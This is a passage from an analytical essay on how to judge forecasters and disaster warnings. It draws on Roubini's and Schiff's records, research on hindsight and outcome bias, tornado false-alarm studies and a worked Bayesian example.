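| Roubini, August 2006 | The housing slump is enough by itself to cause a recession | A recession began in December 2007 |
| Roubini, 2006 | No American growth in the last quarter of the year | Growth of 3% |
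| Roubini, October 2008 | Hundreds of hedge funds fail, and the government closes the markets for a week or two | Hundreds of funds closed, but the markets stayed open |
| Roubini, January 2009 | Oil stays below $40 all year | It ended the year just under $80 |
| Roubini, March 2009 | The S&P 500 falls below 600 that year | It never closed below 676 and ended at 1,115 |
| Roubini, 2022 | A long American recession through 2023 | The economy grew by nearly 3% |
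| Schiff, 2006 | A "real financial crisis" in the United States | It came in 2008 |
| Schiff, 2007 | The mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fail | The government took them over in September 2008 |
| Schiff, before 2008 | The dollar collapses | It rose during the crisis |
| Schiff, before 2008 | Foreign shares do better than American ones | They fell further in 2008 |

Roubini's successful call was specific. In a speech at the IMF in September 2006, he foresaw the downfall of subprime mortgage lenders and danger to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the banks (Gomstyn 2008, *The Man Who Saw It Coming*). But the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff told Gomstyn that Roubini had "called the recession repeatedly for many years". *The many crises of Nouriel Roubini*, a critique published by the Centre for Independent Studies, points out that he also retreated at the wrong moment. In January 2007,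 11 months before the recession began, he wrote that an outright recession was now less likely, after his forecast of zero growth had failed.

The three failures from October 2008 to March 2009 come from a list by Joe Keohane of the *Boston Globe*, which the economist Stephen Kirchner reposted in *Roubini* (2011). Keohane says none of the October forecast came true, which is slightly unfair, since hundreds of hedge funds did close that quarter. The forecast for share prices also failed. According to Crossing Wall Street's *Nouriel Roubini Three Years Ago*, Roubini expected the companies in the index to earn $50 to $60 a share and investors to pay 10 to 12 times those earnings. The companies earned $56.86, but investors paid nearly 20 times that. He judged the recession's effect on profits correctly but not how quickly confidence would return. In late April 2009 he was still advising people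 to stay in cash and government bonds, according to Kiplinger's *Dr. Doom Lightens Up*. The index rose another 30 percent by December.

The table can't give Roubini's success rate, because critics choose failures just as admirers choose successes. He also doesn't always predict a crisis. At a conference in May 2014, he said that many risks had receded, and joked that people should call him "Dr. Boom" next to Schiff, who sat on the same panel (Fortune's *Nouriel Roubini call me Dr. Boom* (2014)). The American expansion lasted almost six more years.

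Schiff's case shows that a correct warning may do little good for the people who follow it. The Wall Street Journal reported that his investments did much worse than American shares in 2008, when those shares fell by nearly 40 percent (Credit Writedowns' *Wall Street Journal* (2009)). His clients owned foreign shares and commodities because he expected the rest of the world to escape the American slump. In *Peter Schiff Was Wrong* (2009), Mike Shedlock says he spoke to Schiff clients who had lost 40 to 70 percent. Shedlock sold competing investment advice, and in *Mish Shedlock Exposed* Schiff later called the article misleading marketing, but the fall in foreign shares is not in dispute.

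According to Institutional Economics' *Right Forecast, Wrong Trade*, Schiff admitted that he had not expected the dollar to rise, but said that it would still fall and that foreign shares would still do better. Ten years later the dollar was higher against other major currencies, and American shares had done much better than foreign ones. Gold, which he has recommended for decades, rose from under $900 an ounce at the start of 2009 to more than $4,000 in October 2025, but American shares rose by more over the same period.

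### The dollar crisis of 2004 to 2007

Like Schiff, many leading economists in the mid-2000s expected the dollar to fall, but they warned of a different crisis from the one that came. The United States was importing far more than it exported, and its government was running a large budget deficit. Foreigners, especially Asian central banks, covered the gap by buying American bonds. The economists argued that if these purchases stopped, the dollar would plunge, interest rates would jump and a deep recession would follow. Crossing Wall Street's *Nouriel Roubini, the Prophet* recounts that Roubini told the *New Yorker* much the same before he turned to housing.

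China did not sell. The crisis began when banks stopped lending to one another, and frightened investors everywhere bought American government bonds, which pushed the dollar up. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* explains that these economists overlooked the banks because they studied net flows of money between countries, which mirror the trade balance. European banks were borrowing huge sums in dollars and lending them back to Americans, and the two flows largely cancelled out in the net figures. America's trade deficit with the euro area was modest, so it did not look alarming.

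Brad Setser, who had written the best-known dollar warning with Roubini, argues in his Council on Foreign Relations article that the forecast was partly right. Private foreign investors had been investing about $200 billion a year, net, in American shares and bonds. At the end of 2006 this demand disappeared, and they then withdrew about $350 billion a year. With the trade deficit to finance as well, the gap was close to $1 trillion. Private money was flowing into emerging economies instead, and the governments there bought the dollars and lent them back to the United States. In his view, the trigger he had described did occur, but foreign central banks prevented the crash. He concedes that he and Roubini had underestimated how willing they would be to do so.

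Setser also considers the opposite explanation, that heavy buying by central banks raised bond prices and drove private investors away. He thinks it less likely because the dollar was falling against the euro at the same time. That is reasonable, but one episode isn't enough to establish which came first. Even if he is right, his warning came true for a different reason than the one he gave.

The dollar warnings may have done some good, since the US Treasury worked hard to reassure Beijing. They also drew attention away from the banks, a harm that a count of false alarms leaves out.

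### Why people who overreact call more rare events

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. Most people would trust a forecaster who made such a prediction more than one who did not, if they knew nothing else about either. In Denrell and Fang's view, this can be a mistake.

Extreme outcomes are rare and the evidence for them is usually weak. People who take this into account will seldom predict one, while those who overreact to evidence will predict them often and occasionally be right.

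An invented example shows the size of the effect. An economic indicator follows a bell curve, and each year two forecasters receive the same clue about it, half information and half noise. The best forecast is half as far from the average as the clue suggests. The careful forecaster makes that forecast, while the overreactor takes the clue at face value. An outcome counts as extreme if it is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, which happens about 67 times in 1,000.

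| In 1,000 forecasts | Extreme outcomes correctly called (of 67) | False extreme calls | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 11 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Overreactor | 44 | 100 | 1.00 |

A reporter looking for someone who called an extreme event will find the overreactor four times as often as the careful forecaster, although the overreactor's typical error is about 40 percent larger. A listener who badly wants to avoid misses doesn't need the overreactor, because the careful forecasts contain the same information. The listener could catch the same 44 events by using the careful forecasts and halving the forecast level at which they act.

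The example assumes that both people have equally good evidence. If some forecasters know more, they too will make more extreme calls, and a correct extreme call will partly reflect their knowledge. In fields where skill varies a lot and luck matters little, one success therefore shows skill. Denrell contrasts sprinting, where an unskilled outsider never wins an Olympic final, with trading shares, where an unskilled outsider can easily make a fortune.

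Overreaction to weak evidence seems to be common. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, and that less experienced people do so more. They found a similar pattern in betting and financial markets.

Denrell and Fang tested their argument in two laboratory experiments. Participants whose bold predictions came true made less accurate predictions on average than the rest. Warwick Business School, where Denrell then taught, quotes him as saying that tolerance for risk and for being a nonconformist was associated with wild predictions.

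Denrell and Fang then turned to professionals, using the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast, and compared each economist's record on such outcomes with their overall accuracy. Economists with better records on extreme outcomes were less accurate overall.

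The economist with the highest number of correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record, according to Denrell's *Harvard Business Review* interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, against 17.4 percent for the others. Denrell also mentions Sung Won Sohn, who correctly forecast high inflation after visiting a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55 in the two previous surveys.

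Three years is a short sample, and all the economists were forecasting the same few outcomes, as a critic at Daily Speculations points out. The critic adds that the result is close to automatic, because anyone whose forecasts are often far from the average will have large errors. That is partly true, but Denrell and Fang are making the same point, since straying from the average also produces the famous successes.

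A more important limit is that these events were nothing like a financial crisis. In 2003, when short-term interest rates were around 1 percent, a rate of 1.25 percent would have counted as extreme under the 20 percent rule. The study also doesn't compare forecasters who were equally bold. Among people who make the same number of dramatic predictions, those who are right more often probably know more. So the study gives good reason not to rank Roubini above a cautious economist for predicting the 2008 crisis, but no reason to rank him below another pessimist who missed it.

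Judging forecasters only after a disaster rewards those who always predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast for each with one that was always far higher. Across all outcomes, the best forecasts had an average error of 0.64, and the extreme forecasts 2.51. When only the highest 5 percent of outcomes were counted, the ranking reversed, with an average error of 1.35 for the best forecasts and 1.16 for the extreme ones.

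### Tetlock's experts and the "right mistake"

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat these experts, though the Journal of Accountancy's summary that they did no better than dart-throwing monkeys is a little harsh.

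Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. Hedgehogs gave higher probabilities to drastic change, so they got credit for some upheavals that foxes had thought unlikely. But they also predicted many that never came, and they scored worse overall. They did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields.

When their forecasts failed, many experts argued that they had not really been wrong. Some said that the event had almost happened or was merely late. Others said "I made the right mistake", meaning that overestimating a danger was better than overlooking it. During the Cold War, for example, one could argue that it was safer to exaggerate the threat of Soviet intentions than to trust them.

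The defence that a false alarm is better than a miss is sometimes sound, because a miss can do far more harm. That justifies taking precautions at a low probability, but it does not justify stating a higher probability than one believes. If an expert quietly raises the probability to allow for the harm, a decision-maker who also allows for it will count it twice. The defence is also available after every false alarm, so it deserves weight only if the expert said beforehand that the warning was worth giving even if it proved wrong. When Tetlock rescored the forecasts to penalise overpredicting change less, the gap between hedgehogs and foxes narrowed, but the hedgehogs still did not outperform the foxes.

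### What forecasters gain from extreme predictions

Forecasters also have reasons to exaggerate that are unrelated to the evidence. Suppose 50 economists compete for attention, and each knows that the chance of a recession next year is 10 percent. If 49 predict growth, they will probably be right but will share the credit, so each can expect less than 2 percent of it. The one who predicts a recession has a 10 percent chance of getting all the credit, and so gains by making a forecast that he or she believes is probably wrong.

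LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarises a formal version of this argument by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler. In their model, forecasters who want to beat one another state probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than they believe, and so look overconfident even if they aren't. Lichtendahl and Winkler advise decision-makers to move stated probabilities back towards 50 percent. For rare disasters, moving them towards the base rate makes more sense, because moving a 3 percent estimate towards 50 percent would greatly inflate it.

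The *Wall Street Journal* survey provides some evidence that such incentives matter. Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (2004) examined the survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2002 and found signs that independent forecasters, who depend more on publicity, made more radical predictions than those working for banks and securities firms. Most of the economists also did worse than a rule that assumed no change. Mitchell and Pearce could not confirm an earlier study's finding that forecasters become more extreme as they age.

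Other forecasters may have an incentive to stay close to the average forecast. An economist at a large bank, for example, may lose more from being wrong alone than from being wrong with everybody else. As a result, the public debate has a few loud outliers and a cautious majority, and neither group's forecasts quite match what its members believe.

A forecaster can also choose a probability they can defend whatever happens. FT Alphaville calls this the 40 percent rule, and says Roubini used it in October 2010 for the chance that the American economy would slide back into recession. If the recession came, he had warned of it, and if it didn't, he had called it less likely than not. *Nouriel Roubini issues 'perfect storm' warning for stocks* (Goff, 2012) reports that he also gave a one-in-three chance that several troubles would combine to slow the world economy from 2013. But NYU Stern's *Prof.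 Nouriel Roubini predicts a "perfect storm" of global economic weakness* quotes him telling CNBC that his "prediction for the perfect storm" was 2013, and the excerpt gives no probability. The storm did not come, which makes the prediction quoted from CNBC wrong but is almost no evidence against a one-in-three forecast.

FT Alphaville still defends bold forecasts. Its writer thought Roubini's 2006 speech would have been valuable even if the recession had been mild, because it explained how a housing slump would spread through the financial system. That seems right, and it is a good reason to read a warning's argument closely, but not to believe the warner's next forecast, on a subject where the argument may be much weaker.

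### The whole list of forecasts

The *Foresights* page on Roubini's website describes him as "Dr. Realist" and lists ten successful judgements from 1989 to 2025. It includes none of the failures in the table. One entry credits him with arguing that Greece would stay in the euro. But in May 2012 he wrote for the commentary site Project Syndicate that Greece was highly likely to default and leave the euro that year or the next.

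Most people would be similarly selective in listing their own forecasts, so a decision-maker should ask for a complete list. It should contain every public forecast the person has made on the subject, with its date, deadline and probability. It should include forecasts that nothing would happen, because without them a reader can't distinguish someone who foresaw a particular crisis from someone who always expects one.

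Much of this record already exists for some economists. The *Wall Street Journal* has published its panel's forecasts since 1981, with each economist's name and employer, though mostly as single figures without probabilities. Someone who warns through books, speeches and television interviews leaves no such record, so an assistant would have to reconstruct it from archives, using search terms that also find what the person said in years without a warning.

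People who dismiss a warning should also be asked for their record. In February 2005 Alan Greenspan told Congress that he did not expect anything resembling a collapsing housing bubble, and forecasters as a group missed nearly every recession when forecasting a year ahead. An official who finds that a famous pessimist has a poor record has learned only how much to trust that pessimist. The optimists' record on the same question may be no better.

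## Experiments and field studies on hindsight and on crying wolf

Anyone who checks a person's old forecasts already knows how most of them turned out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome changes people's view of the forecasts, and of the officials who acted on them or didn't. The best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from studies of tornado warnings.

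### A war with four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account left out the outcome, but the students saw a list of four possible ones. One group learned nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three groups got a false outcome. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

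| Ending the students had read | British win | Gurkhas win | Stalemate without peace | Stalemate with peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 21% | 32% | 12% |
| British win | 57% | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| Gurkhas win | 30% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| Stalemate without peace | 26% | 17% | 48% | 10% |
| Stalemate with peace | 33% | 16% | 24% | 27% |

Each group rated the ending it had read as more likely than the uninformed group did, whether or not that ending was true. Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read an ending gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading an ending also affected which facts the students thought mattered. Students who read that the British had won gave an average importance rating of 5.8 out of 7 to the fact that British officers learned caution only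 after sharp reverses, compared with 4.3 among uninformed students. Knowing the outcome probably has a similar effect on members of an inquiry when they pick one memo out of a thousand.

People can be right to raise their estimate of an outcome's probability after learning that it happened, because the outcome can teach them something about how likely it was. Fischhoff therefore told 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, so that their answers could be compared with those of uninformed students. The informed students still rated the reported ending 9.2 points too high on average, though the effect was weaker and partly absent for the Gurkha war. Students who had to guess the answers of uninformed students at other universities overshot by 8.7 points.

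Fischhoff also describes a study he did with Ruth Beyth on people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chance of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

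Hindsight can therefore distort memories of false alarms as well as of ignored warnings. A minister might order vaccine because she thinks a pandemic is 30 percent likely. If no pandemic comes, she will tend to remember being less worried than she was, and her order will seem stranger to her than it did when she signed it.

### How large the bias is

More than 800 papers deal with hindsight bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of the people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations, an effect they called small.

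Guilbault and colleagues found larger hindsight effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. They also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Warnings of disaster concern real events with bad outcomes, so hindsight bias in judging them may be somewhat smaller than average.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The other failed replication, by Pinto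 in 2024, also looked at symptoms of depression, and its summary is worded almost exactly like Seda's. The two may report the same data, in which case there is only one failure.

Part of the variation may arise because researchers measure different things and call them all hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". People can hold one without the others. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it occurred.

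Roese and Vohs suggest that people's stake in the outcome also affects hindsight. People who felt in control tend to say that nobody could have seen a failure coming, which spares them the blame, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying that they knew. After a crisis, officials are therefore likely to understate how foreseeable it was, and commentators to overstate it.

### A drawbridge in Duluth

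Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested how hindsight affects a decision about a precaution. They played half-hour tapes with slides to 76 Stanford students. One group heard a planning committee in the city of Duluth discuss whether to hire an operator for a new drawbridge through the winter. Ice or a loose boat could lodge under the bridge, dam the river and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the city should hire the operator if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent a year.

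The other students heard a trial. The city had not hired an operator, a flood had come in the first winter, and the owner of a damaged bakery was suing. The witnesses and the evidence were almost identical. The judge told the students to hold the city responsible only if the chance of a flood had been above 10 percent, given what the city knew when it decided.

In the committee group, 24 percent would have hired the operator, but 58 percent of the ordinary trial group found the city negligent for not hiring one. A third group heard the trial with an added warning from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of the ways things might have turned out differently. In that group, 56 percent still found the city negligent.

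With so few students, the gap is imprecise. It is 33 points when the two trial groups are combined, but could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 54. A trial also prompts people to look for somebody to blame, which a planning meeting does not, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap. The students judged alone, while real jurors discuss a case.

A modest bias can more than double the number of people who think a decision was wrong, probably because the verdict depends on whether their estimate of the risk crosses a threshold. Of the 76 students, 14 put the chance of a flood at exactly 5 percent and 11 at exactly 15 percent, and moving from one of these round numbers to the other is enough to reverse the verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that some students may have chosen the verdict first and then a number to suit it. Most decisions about warnings have a similar threshold, because the official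 either acts or doesn't.

### Judging a decision by its result

Even when people know the odds, the outcome affects how they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), giving it 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the probabilities in both cases, so the death gave them no reason to think the operation had been riskier than it seemed.

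Baron and Hershey asked the last eight of their 20 students whether the result should count in judging a decision. Seven said no, though they had let it count themselves, and one was unsure.

Twenty students is a small sample, but this finding has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the story. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original, where students saw both versions and some remembered their earlier answer. It was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that results should not count.

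The outcome of a decision is a legitimate clue to its quality when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. If a bridge collapses and the engineers kept no records, we can reasonably suspect that they ignored something. The outcome becomes a weaker clue as we learn more about what they knew.

A harmless outcome makes a reasonable precaution look foolish in the same way. Baron and Hershey tested something close to this by having students rate a man's choice between $200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $300. He would learn the gamble's result either way. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when he learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 when he learned that he would have won the $300. Across all the gambles in the experiment, learning what the rejected option would have brought changed the ratings by 5.0 points, about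 half the effect of learning that the chosen gamble had won or lost.

An official who acts on a warning is like the man who takes the $200. He accepts a known loss to avoid a risk, and if the harm never comes, everyone can see that he would have done better to take the chance, but nobody can see the cases in which he would have lost.

Suppose Duluth had hired the operator and the yearly chance of a flood was 15 percent, well above the level that justified the expense. There would still be a 44 percent chance of no flood danger in the first five winters. In that case, the city would have spent $500,000 on an operator it had not yet needed, and a councillor who called the expense a waste would sound sensible.

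### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does not reduce it. The judge in the Duluth experiment tried this without success, and Kamin and Rachlinski list several earlier studies with the same result. Asking people to try harder, making the task matter more to them personally, and rewarding them for unbiased answers did not help either.

Making people explain how things could have gone otherwise works better. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms, learned which diagnosis was correct and then estimated how likely each diagnosis had seemed. Those who first had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be right showed less bias, though it did not disappear. The Duluth jurors only had to think about other outcomes, not write anything down, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that this is why the judge's advice failed.

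Thinking of other ways an event could have turned out seems to reduce hindsight bias only up to two or three alternatives. People who have to produce ten find it hard, take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, and end up more biased than before.

Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Both can be true if the average combines a method that helps a little with several that don't help at all, but together they suggest that the benefit is likely to be modest. Experience doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. The 1991 review found less bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 review, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

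Someone reviewing a warning can easily apply this method. Before judging the regulators who rejected Brooksley Born's questions about derivatives, a reviewer could write down two ways AIG might have survived 2008. The reviewer could also list two ways a bank's unrepaired mainframe might have failed before calling the year 2000 repairs a waste.

A record made at the time helps in a different way, by replacing memory. Fischhoff and Beyth could not have shown that people misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips without keeping the original figures. A useful record would contain the probability the official had in mind, the reasons on both sides and the other warnings that arrived in the same period. The other warnings matter because people forget irrelevant messages first.

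Even if the record is perfect, a reader who knows the outcome will give too much weight to the passages that fit it. The only way to prevent this completely is to keep the outcome from the person judging. Kamin and Rachlinski mention a proposal to split negligence trials so that jurors decide whether a precaution was reasonable before they hear about the accident. They doubt that this is practical, because jurors will guess from the fact that there is a trial that something went wrong.

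Hindsight would be easier to avoid with warnings that few people remember. A regulator could give reviewers 50 old tips about possible frauds, without saying which proved right, and ask which had deserved a closer look. The answers would also show how often a careful reader would have followed up a false tip.

### How tornado warnings get their score

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when radar or a spotter indicates that a tornado is forming or on the ground. The warning tells people in a marked area to take shelter at once and usually lasts less than an hour. Afterwards the service checks whether a tornado touched down there while the warning was in effect. In 2003, about 76 percent of warnings were false alarms.

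Lindsey Barnes and colleagues questioned many forecasters' assumption that such a high ratio of false alarms teaches people to ignore warnings. In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), where they wrote "rate" for "ratio", they argued that research on how people respond to warnings gave this assumption little support. They also thought the ratio was too crude. If a tornado touches down just outside the marked area, the warning counts as a false alarm, just as it would if the sky had stayed clear, though people who watched the tornado pass would probably not see it that way.

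Residents' experience is a poor guide to the official false-alarm ratio. Suppose a warning covers 600 square miles, and a tornado a quarter of a mile wide travels eight miles through it. The tornado hits two square miles, or one part in 300. The Weather Service scores the warning as correct, but almost everyone who took shelter finds their street undamaged. If false alarms do change people's behaviour, they must do so partly through what people hear from the news and neighbours.

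### Do false alarms cost lives?

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in deaths and injuries. The false-alarm ratio varies across the United States. Using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they estimated whether a tornado killed or injured more people where the ratio was higher, holding other factors constant.

Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected tornado deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. The ranges come from measuring the ratio over different areas and periods, and the effect appeared in all of them. Tornadoes killed roughly 50 Americans a year during the study period, so a difference of this size across the whole country would mean about 6 to 15 more deaths a year. Simmons and Sutter estimate that the fall in the national ratio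 over those years reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

This is the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect, because it measures casualties rather than what people say they would do. But nobody assigned false alarms to places at random. Tornadoes in the Southeast, for example, often come at night or behind trees and hills, and many people there live in mobile homes. If such places also have more false alarms, and the calculation does not fully adjust for these differences, some of the deaths attributed to false alarms have other causes. The calculation also does not show whether anyone ignored a warning.

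Surveys have tried to fill that gap, and they disagree.

| Researchers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues (2015) | Telephone survey of people who had been near tornadoes | Fewer people took protective action in counties with higher actual ratios, but people's own idea of the ratio did not predict what they did |
| Ripberger and colleagues (2015) | Regional survey with an imaginary warning, matched to official records | People who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would act |
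| Lim and colleagues (2019) | Four surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast | Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted protective action |

Trainor's result supports Simmons and Sutter, but it is unclear how the false-alarm ratio could influence people if they don't know how often their local warnings are false. They may pick it up indirectly, from broadcasters who sound bored or neighbours who stay outside. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, which would also weaken Simmons and Sutter's casualty result.

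Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, and that residents overestimated the accuracy of the warnings. Ripberger and colleagues asked people how they would respond to an imaginary warning, which is weaker evidence than how people responded to real ones.

In a laboratory, researchers can vary false alarms at random, which they can't do in a survey. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide, over a series of simulated nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and an untreated freeze cost much more. A computer gave advice that was wrong more often for some groups than for others. People made worse decisions when false alarms were either very frequent or very rare. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of a freeze to the forecast improved both the decisions and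 people's willingness to follow the advice.

Together, these studies suggest that false alarms probably have a moderate effect when they are very common, but they give little support to the idea that each one does noticeable harm. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service's own review found that most of the residents it interviewed had not taken shelter at the first warning, and that frequent sirens had dulled their reaction. That explanation is plausible, but the review started from a disaster and did not show how the same people behaved when a siren sounded and no tornado came.

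### Fewer false alarms and more missed tornadoes

The national false-alarm ratio has fallen only a little since 2003, to about 70 percent in recent years. Brooks and Correia (2018) traced much of the improvement to 2012, when the Weather Service shortened its warnings and apparently put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. The share of tornadoes it warned about and the average advance notice also fell that year.

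Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and advance notice affect casualties about equally. They concluded that the service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If they are right, the change in 2012 brought no clear gain, and only better forecasts, which detect more tornadoes with fewer false alarms, would help.

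The fear of crying wolf can thus change how people who give warnings behave, whether or not it changes the public's response. This may have happened with epidemics. Critics accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating H1N1 flu in 2009. It did not declare the West African Ebola epidemic an international emergency until August 2014, after more than 900 people had died. Some commentators suspected that the earlier criticism had made it cautious, though there were other reasons for the delay, including governments' fear of lost trade.

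### From tornadoes to pandemics and crashes

Tornado warnings are frequent and brief, and they come from a single source. A county in Oklahoma may have several in one spring, and everyone knows by nightfall whether a tornado came. Warnings of systemic risk are rarer, come from many people, often run for years and may remain undecided after a decade. Hardly anyone could learn a false-alarm ratio from them, so the 12 to 29 percent increase in tornado deaths can't be applied to banking or disease.

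Some responses also take more time or money than others. Sheltering takes a few minutes, so a person can reasonably do it even if three warnings in four are false. A vaccination campaign or a large increase in bank capital costs billions, and people are likely to remember the wasted money for longer if the warning proves false. Hurricane evacuation falls in between, since leaving home for several days is expensive. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed people on the Carolina coast who had faced evacuation orders for two hurricanes in 1996, and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on the decision to leave the second time. But the study covered one region in one season, and the storms were two months apart.

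In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie advises agencies to explain why an alarm was false. She writes that people who understand the reason will usually respond just as readily the next time. She also distinguishes the effect of a single false alarm from that of repeated ones. She adds that people can feel foolish for having believed a warning, which may matter more for a minister who defended a large budget than for a family that spent ten minutes in the basement.

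The note's treatment of the evidence on repeated alarms is less careful. It cites the 2007 article by Barnes and colleagues for the claim that many false alarms about a hazard make people less likely to act on later warnings, but the article's purpose was to question that claim.

The advice about explanation should also apply to systemic warnings, since it does not depend on how often they are issued. In an extreme case in January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile to residents' phones and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Many people looked for confirmation and watched what others were doing before they acted, and some had symptoms of traumatic stress afterwards. The agency could at least give a clear reason, because an employee had sent a live alert during a drill. Someone who wrongly predicted a financial crisis seldom has such a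 simple explanation.

The hindsight experiments match systemic warnings more closely than the tornado data do. Participants judge a single, unrepeatable event from incomplete evidence, knowing how it ended, as does anyone who looks back at the 2008 financial crisis or the year 2000 bug. But most participants were students who read a page of text and had nothing at stake. People who lost their savings, or who spent a career on the software repairs, may judge the past more harshly or more kindly.

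## How much a warning should change a decision

A minister who hears a new warning has to act before anyone knows whether it will prove right. The arithmetic for deciding how to respond is short, although some of the numbers are guesses. Suppose a respected engineer warns that the national payments system could fail for weeks within the next five years.

### From a base rate to a probability

1. Start with the base rate. Suppose such failures have happened in 2 percent of comparable five-year periods.
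2. Turn it into odds. A 2 percent chance means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
3. Estimate the likelihood ratio. Suppose this engineer would give such a warning 40 percent of the time if the danger was real and 4 percent of the time if it was not. The ratio is 10.
4. Multiply the odds by the ratio, which turns 1 to 49 into 10 to 49.
5. Turn the odds back into a probability by dividing 10 by 59, which gives 17 percent.

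The minister should now think the failure more than eight times as likely as before, but should still expect it not to happen. Business red zones have a likelihood ratio of 6.1, so the same steps raise a 12 percent base rate for banking crises to 45 percent, the rate Greenwood and colleagues found after red zones.

People tend to ignore base rates. Beck describes a 1973 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people short personality descriptions. They told one group that the descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The odds that a description belonged to an engineer should have been more than five times as high in the second group, but people seemed to judge mainly by how much the person sounded like an engineer. A vivid account of how the payments system might collapse could similarly lead a minister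 to overlook how often such warnings prove right.

The 4 percent is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on how often the engineer was right to stay silent, which no one recorded. A range is enough to start with. A ratio of 3 would give an answer of 6 percent, and a ratio of 20 would give 29 percent.

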